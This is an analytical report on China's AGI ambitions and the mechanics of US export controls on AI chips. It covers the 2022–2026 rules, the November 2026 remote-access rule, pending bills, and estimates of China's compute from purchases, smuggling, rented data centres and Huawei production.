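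Companies may also influence the government. The five-year plan gives them a larger part in national decisions about technology and more freedom to choose their methods on state-funded projects. Executives who believe in AGI could use that position to persuade officials.

### How fast could China switch?

The Politburo could make AGI a national priority in one meeting, but assembling the hardware would take longer. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in her DigiChina contribution that many Chinese state bodies run their own small data centres, which compete for the same limited pool of AI chips. The government is building a national computing network to send work to idle machines, which she sees as a way to get more out of existing hardware.

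Such a network would be of limited help in a race to AGI. Sending thousands of separate jobs to spare machines is much easier than getting tens of thousands of chips in different places to train one model together. A single giant cluster would be more useful, but the planners only want to assess whether to build ultra-large clusters. One English version of the plan calls for their "demonstration and construction", but the Chinese verb *lunzheng* (论证), translated there as "demonstration", means to examine the case for something. Chan saw no sign in February 2026 that Beijing was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent, and Transformer later reported no concerted move to centralise computing power.

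China might also be hiding a project. Chan replies that a government with something to hide would probably stop the country's executives from talking about AGI so much. This argument is fairly weak, because companies could talk openly while a secret programme ran elsewhere. The shortage of chips is a better reason to doubt that China has a secret project. One big enough to compete with American laboratories would have to take chips from companies that badly want them, and those companies would notice.

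A country can be a fast follower without a secret project or a declared race. It can stay some months behind, let American companies pay for the failed experiments, and speed up when it sees what works. For some purposes, that may be enough to make it a rival. If the aim of denial is to give American developers time for safety work, a follower three months behind puts them under much the same pressure whether or not its government is seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

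The rival premise is therefore well supported in its modest form, that several capable Chinese developers want AGI and would pursue it harder with more chips. Little evidence supports the stronger form, that the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI first in order to dominate. Only the stronger form supports the fear that China has already begun a crash programme.

### Can talk of a race start one?

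Rendall and colleagues share Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that race talk could push China into the stronger form. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes how this might happen. When each side assumes that the other's gain is its own loss, officials see even precautions as hostile, and anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be giving up an advantage.

The direct evidence is thin. Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. The remark suggests that American rhetoric can weaken these people's position, but it does not show that any policy changed as a result.

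A better test is what Beijing did after American announcements. The State Council issued AI+ a month after the Action Plan. It set targets for adoption, which counts slightly against the theory, although officials had probably drafted most of it by then. The five-year plan, which followed in March 2026, has a clause on general AI and talks of strategic initiative. The theory predicts that order of events, but there are other explanations. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who also finds the new plan more concerned with security, points out in DigiChina that the previous one predated both generative AI and the American chip controls. Either could have changed the planners' minds even without speeches about a race.

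The controls and the rhetoric are also separate causes. An official who cannot count on buying American chips will want Chinese ones, even if he has never thought about AGI. Growing self-reliance is therefore evidence of a reaction to denial, but it is little evidence of whether China has adopted the American goal of building AGI. To confirm the theory, researchers would need more specific evidence, such as official documents that cite the American pursuit of AGI as a reason for a Chinese programme, or a jump in state spending on AGI that soon follows an American announcement and isn't explained by a technical breakthrough.

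### Signs of a change

Chan proposes three signs that would show Beijing was racing: a rush to import chips, centralised computing power and a turn away from open models. The wording of official plans is a fourth, but all four signs can mislead.

| Sign | Latest evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing lets companies import as many advanced chips as they can | In February 2026 it was still limiting purchases of Nvidia's H200 to help Chinese chipmakers | A government that expected a long race might do the same |
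| Beijing gathers computing power for one project | No takeover of company data centres by spring 2026, but a plan to assess very large clusters | Large clusters also serve ordinary customers |
| Leading developers stop publishing their models | In February 2026 they were still publishing versions of their best ones | Publishing helps a developer that is behind to win users |
| Official plans give AGI a deadline or a budget | One clause in March 2026, with neither | Plans can understate what follows |

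In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they did not think China was obviously behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. However, their sources on Chinese behaviour date from April 2026 or earlier, so they could have missed a shift later in the year.

Some of these signs are also missing in the United States. The US government has not taken over companies' data centres, and it has loosened its controls on chip sales, yet American companies are clearly competing to build AGI. The table lists signs of a state-led race, so Chinese companies could be in a race of their own without any of these signs appearing.

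The best evidence of Beijing's goal would be how it allocates scarce chips. A government that mainly wants wide adoption needs chips in many places, to run models for factories, hospitals and local officials. If Beijing instead gave a large share to one or two laboratories for training, it would be accepting slower adoption for a better chance at AGI.

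## How the US chip controls work

American export rules partly determine how scarce advanced chips are in China. The rules require licences for certain chips, and the US government has repeatedly changed which chips need one and how readily officials grant it. Since November 2026 the rules have also restricted data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

### Items, licences and reach

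BIS's Export Administration Regulations give each controlled item a number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. A seller needs a licence for a listed item only if the rules require one for its destination, its buyer or its intended use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations. Sellers need a licence to send specified goods to these organisations, whatever country the organisations are in.

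BIS reviews licence applications under one of three standards. Under a *presumption of denial*, it refuses the licence unless there is a strong reason for an exception. Under *case-by-case review*, it weighs each sale without a stated preference for approval or denial. Under a *presumption of approval*, it grants the licence unless it finds a problem. The same licence requirement can therefore effectively ban sales to some buyers while only adding paperwork for others.

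TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, so a control covering only goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. BIS covers them through the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US controls to foreign-made items if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. The controls can also apply after a chip's first sale, when its owner ships it to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country.

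Many of the rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a prohibited buyer or use. Being aware that one is highly probable counts as knowledge, so a seller with good reason to be suspicious can't protect itself by not asking questions.

### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is *total processing performance* (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

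$$\text{TPP} = 1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832.$$

The TPP formula multiplies by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures only a chip's arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running large models. Developers also need fast connections between chips to train one model on thousands of them.

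The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had an arithmetic performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia could therefore avoid the controls by slowing a chip's connections without reducing its arithmetic performance. It did this with the H800, which DeepSeek later used.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with one for *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would be as powerful (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023). Since then a chip has needed a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

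The density test stops chipmakers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's 814 square millimetres, so its density would still be about 19. To pass both tests, a designer has to get less performance out of the same silicon, which costs money but is possible. Nvidia did this with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. The H20 kept its fast memory, so it remained useful for running models.

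BIS prepared for this kind of response with a "grey zone". According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), sellers of some chips below the main limits have to notify BIS before selling them, and BIS can then restrict those chips too. Designers can aim just below any numerical limit, so BIS has to keep revising its limits or keep the power to stop individual products.

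### Widening the controls, 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule also restricted what Americans anywhere could do to support Chinese chipmaking, even when no American product was involved. This matters because chip factories need engineers to install and maintain their machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security later described the purpose of its 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

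In the first year of the controls, BIS saw Chinese organisations using third countries to obtain or use restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The October 2023 rule therefore extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Licence applications for most buyers there had a presumption of approval, while those for buyers in China had a presumption of denial. The rule also covered any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

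In December 2024 BIS restricted more of what China needs to make its own AI chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes new controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment and foreign-made goods. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed next to a processor. Without it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly, so a Chinese designer with a good processor would still have a poor AI chip.

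A Chinese designer could also get around the controls by ordering an AI chip from a foreign factory and describing it as something less powerful. In January 2025 BIS issued due diligence rules for factories and for the companies that package and test chips. The rules required factories to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless the designer was approved or other acceptable evidence showed that the finished product was not one.

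### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its most ambitious chip rule in its last days in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred from buying the chips. Most countries could import computing power only up to a national limit.

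That limit was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). This is about 50,000 H100s per country, at 15,832 TPP each. A government that promised to protect the chips could get up to twice as many. Each customer could order up to 26.9 million TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

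Large cloud companies could get one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models, initially those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Without that control, a company could have kept its chips at home and sent the finished model abroad.

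*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments. These aims can conflict. A cap on sales to India or Brazil keeps the largest data centres in allied hands but also gives those countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

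In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Instead, BIS told suppliers in guidance to treat a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American rules.

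### Licences to sell to China

When the administration reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20 in mid-2025, it gave AMD similar assurances about its chips, as Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reports. In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, whose TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit.

To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, a seller had to meet several conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) sets out:

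- Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50 per cent of those to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship at most 500,000 to China and Macau.
- The recipient had to screen its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.

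The volume limit ensures that China gets fewer of each permitted chip than the United States does. But it applies to each product separately, and it loosens as American sales grow. It could preserve a compute gap while still allowing a Chinese laboratory to build a very large cluster.

Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from licensing records that a House committee chairman released. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals show how much the US government was prepared to allow, but how much China received also depended on Beijing's limits on purchases.

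### Export control of a model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models. It told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

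The reported reason was the models' ability to find serious flaws in software, so the directive fits the cyber case for controls better than the argument about the race to AGI. It was much less selective than the chip rules. BIS can allow one buyer to have an H200 and refuse another, but the directive covered all foreigners and ended up affecting Americans too. It also restricted the use of models over a network, while the Diffusion Rule would have controlled their parameters.

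### The remote access rule

The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 is an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy the best chips had three other ways to get that computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It could rent time in a foreign data centre, have someone divert chips through a third country, or design its own chips and have a foreign factory make them. The new rule deals with all three, but its main addition concerns renting.

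A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. For the H100,

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96,$$

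so 758 chips exceed the limit. National Law Review gives similar figures for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is far too little computing power to train a frontier model. At 40 per cent of their top 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control models. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer import each year without a licence.

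BIS adds up the computing power of *linked data centres*, which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if only a network connects them. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run between two sites. The limit seems easier to avoid for running models than for training them, because under this definition the developer could apparently still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers and use them for separate jobs, such as answering users' questions.

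Suppliers have to check who their customers' customers are. A company selling servers to a data centre in Thailand, for example, must find out how the data centre screens its clients, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The rule also covers a non-Chinese client that trains advanced models for a Chinese company.

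The rule covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts using them to provide restricted access, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not make clear what happens to those that apply in time but have not received a licence by then. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese companies from renting computing power.

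It also exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for a *commercial recommender system*, if the supplier files a report with BIS. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to rank or suggest products or content. The exemption doesn't cover generating new content, and the system must have no other use. A data centre could easily lend the same chips to a language model project overnight, so enforcement depends on knowing what the chips are being used for.

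The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, so the rule does not apply to a Chinese company that rents from an American site. The US government can inspect such a site more easily than one abroad, but the company gets the same computing power.

### The older rule that BIS reinterpreted

BIS also claims that one kind of remote access has been illegal since 2023. The October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now says the rule has always covered exports to data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. It has told companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

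This reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes guidance that providing computing power was not subject to the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. The bill has not passed. A data centre could cite this history in challenging the new rule in court, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

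### Countries, factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. The requirement doesn't apply to recipients with an American headquarters or parent if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with details such as the chips' quantity, TPP and destination. BIS can add more countries.

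The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. Suppliers need no licence under this requirement if BIS has already approved the recipient and every user. The separate limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies.

The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to treat a customer's design as uncontrolled. They now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination, unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. The measure is aimed at Chinese designers but can also disrupt those in friendly countries. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without approval face immediate disruption.

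Finally, the rule formally ends the Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the provisions removed, including the country tiers and the control on model parameters. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains. The Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power most countries could have, whereas the new rule depends more on who uses it. Under the new rule, for example, Malaysia can host a very large American-owned data centre as long as Chinese companies don't rent too much of it.

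### Treasury against Commerce

BIS's press release announcing the remote access rule described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule in this way and that it might be a sign of a breakdown in coordination between agencies, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*.

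Three days before the release, Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, is accused of diverting chips to China, which it denies. According to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list the company for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed to avoid escalation with Beijing.

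Bessent also said that Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. The government had been approving H200s for months. The two chips have equal TPP, but the H200's better memory makes it more capable. When two cabinet members describe the limit differently, companies have good reason to wonder which version BIS will enforce. The text of a rule is only partial evidence for the supply premise, because one department can decide not to use the rule.

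### What Congress may make permanent

BIS can change its own rules without a vote, as it did with the H200, but several bills would leave it less freedom. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary, agreed to put three of them into the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three are likely to become law, but they had not when she reported on 4 December.

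| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, limit remote access and give Congress more oversight | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking tools, then impose American controls on their companies | Cleared for the final defence bill |
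| GAIN AI Act | Let American buyers purchase advanced chips before Chinese ones | Left out of the 2025 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over remote access to chips | Not law |

Blackwell is the generation after the H200 and includes the B200. Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would block such chips for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe an updated text that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. Either version would stop an administration from immediately extending its H200 policy to Blackwell. The remote access provisions might also resolve some of the doubts about BIS's authority.

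An earlier text of the MATCH Act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current text, changed during the negotiations, would require them to get American permission. The GAIN AI Act failed after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support. This year the administration has given lawmakers technical advice but had not endorsed the three bills by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

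A former congressman opposes all three in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), comparing them to a law he voted for in 1998 that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. The warning is fair where customers can buy elsewhere. How well it applies to AI chips depends on how soon other suppliers can offer good ones in large numbers, which the MATCH Act is meant to delay.

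### Can a chip prove where it is?

The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to set rules for tracking chips, without which officials have to rely mainly on paperwork and inspections. One possible method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, a reply after $t$ milliseconds means that the chip is at most

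$$d = \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100t \text{ kilometres}$$

away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres, so it cannot be in mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is but never nearer. A smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a machine near the server, or leave the chip offline, which would itself be suspicious.

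The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called the mechanisms in the bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, though it doesn't show how well the software would withstand a determined smuggler. Checking a chip's location also doesn't identify who is using it, so a company in Beijing can train a model on a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check.

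## How much computing power reaches Chinese developers

Chinese developers get computing power from legally bought foreign chips, stockpiles, smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries and chips designed in China. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a credible total, so any judgement about the supply premise depends on outside researchers' estimates, which differ by a factor of two or more.

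Most of these researchers measure computing power in *H100-equivalents*. They divide a chip's speed with 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H20 counts as about 0.15. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20, which may run trained models better than an H100.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in two parts in April 2026, put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The first part added up the chips from every source. The second estimated that China's workloads needed about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that 20 per cent of its chips are working at any moment, which also gave a total of 2.8 million. The second estimate is weaker support for the first than the match suggests, because ChinaTalk considered anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would give totals between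 1.9 and 5.6 million.

A later estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, is higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that IFP puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million by the end of 2027. By coincidence, CSIS had projected 4.6 million for the end of 2025, but it counted chips regardless of their power and left out smuggling and rented compute.

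Chinese industry figures are compatible with these totals. According to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, the research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect China to have 2,576.5 exaflops of AI computing power in 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). That would equal about 2.6 million H100s if IDC and Inspur measured speed with 16-bit numbers, or 1.3 million if they used 8-bit numbers.

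### Legal purchases and stockpiles

Legal purchases are the easiest part to estimate, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk estimated that these purchases totaled just over 460,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. About 1.5 million H20s made up nearly half of the total. Another quarter came from about 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia sold in the year before BIS closed the gap in its rules.

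The count leaves out chips that Nvidia designed for video games. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says Chinese firms bought more than a million of these for AI in 2026, since they fall just under the export limits. A chip below the limit of 4,800 TPP is equivalent to at most 0.3 of an H100, so a million of them would add at most about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Stockpiles delay the effect of a new rule. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that observers believe Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance hold large reserves of advanced Nvidia chips, and that many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong. Nobody has published a good estimate of either amount. Researchers have probably already counted some of these reserves as purchases or smuggled chips, so adding a separate figure for stockpiles would count those chips twice.

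The largest known stockpile consists of chip parts. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, wrote in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that TSMC had made about 3 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei, which ordered them through another Chinese company. He estimated that the dies could together provide as much computing power as 1 million H100s. Chinese companies had also bought enough high-bandwidth memory for several years after news of the December 2024 restrictions leaked in July 2024.

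### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips allegedly smuggled in indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false claims and undetected cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each might sell.

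The estimate depends mostly on the adjustment for undetected cases. If authorities and journalists have found 80 per cent of the smuggling, the true total is a quarter larger than what they found. If they have found 10 per cent, it is ten times as large. Epoch AI's central guess is that they have found 25 per cent, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. Earlier estimates by ChinaTalk and by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, overlap with Epoch AI's, but the three share data and methods, so their agreement adds little evidence.

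Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. The indictment says that $510 million worth reached China, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The one plea deal in Epoch AI's list of cases covers only 1,776 chips.

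The other large case is Megaspeed, which Commerce put on the Entity List in November 2026. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia had catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites that held about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI treats the remaining 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possibly diverted, but its model includes the possibility that none went to China. They could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia had not yet catalogued.

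ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) adds that the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, and that Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Neither the investigation nor the listing is a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the company denies it. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* also reports an allegation that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese spy, which would not establish where the chips went even if it were true.

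Pressure on transit countries may work better than prosecutions. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring permits to export AI chips. 80,000 Hours reports that China's recorded imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent. Smuggling may have fallen by less, since the trade could have moved to other routes.

### Rented chips

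In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

IFP estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports from Nikkei Asia. IFP puts this rented compute at 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (22 per cent) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027 (32 per cent). The totals also include Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. Press reports do not explain how IFP estimated the rented compute, which is the hardest part to measure, so its accuracy is difficult to judge. IFP made its 2027 forecast before the November rule.

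Other researchers explain their methods, but their results are very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure assumes Chinese companies could have rented roughly all the cloud compute that American laboratories didn't. The lower figure is based on news reports of particular deals and, according to the article, is much closer to the truth.

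Data centres are easier to find than smuggled chips. Using Epoch AI's records, ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, between January and October 2026. It thinks the sites' tenants are probably Chinese. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants, so American officials could cover most of the compute researchers have identified by watching those three sites.

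In ChinaTalk's own model, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If 1.2 million is no more than a fifth of the total, the total must be at least 6 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's April figure. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and such a large increase within seven months is a good reason to treat them that way.

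In a November 2026 post on X, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. His claim is an inference from traces in the models. The US government has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the companies would have had to rent the chips or get them from smugglers. If DePue is right, the controls did not keep these developers from using the best hardware, but the traces are not enough to determine how many chips they had or where the chips were.

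ChinaTalk also estimates that for every 10 percentage points of rented compute the November rule stops, China would reach a given level of frontier compute slightly more than a month later, measured at the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop a little over half of the renting. The rule's effect depends heavily on the exemption for recommender systems. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, whose short-video business relies on such systems.

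The rule has already had some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Shortly before the rule, Oracle cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. David Feith, a Hudson Institute author who supports the controls, cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of the American figure of 6.89 million. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which also defends the controls, assumes much higher production of 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, but still puts their combined computing power at only 4 per cent of Nvidia's. It expects that share to fall to 2 per cent in 2027, even if Huawei doubles its production, because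 Nvidia is growing faster.

The chips are also individually weaker. Feith says that Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, is slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity and more of the components it is short of.

Memory is the scarcest of these components. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a high-bandwidth memory that its South Korean competitors began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. If the stockpile of foreign memory runs out before CXMT solves this problem, Huawei could have more processors than it can use.

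Processors are the other limit. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, still lacks ASML's most precise machines. An Asia Society essay in favour of the controls estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's.

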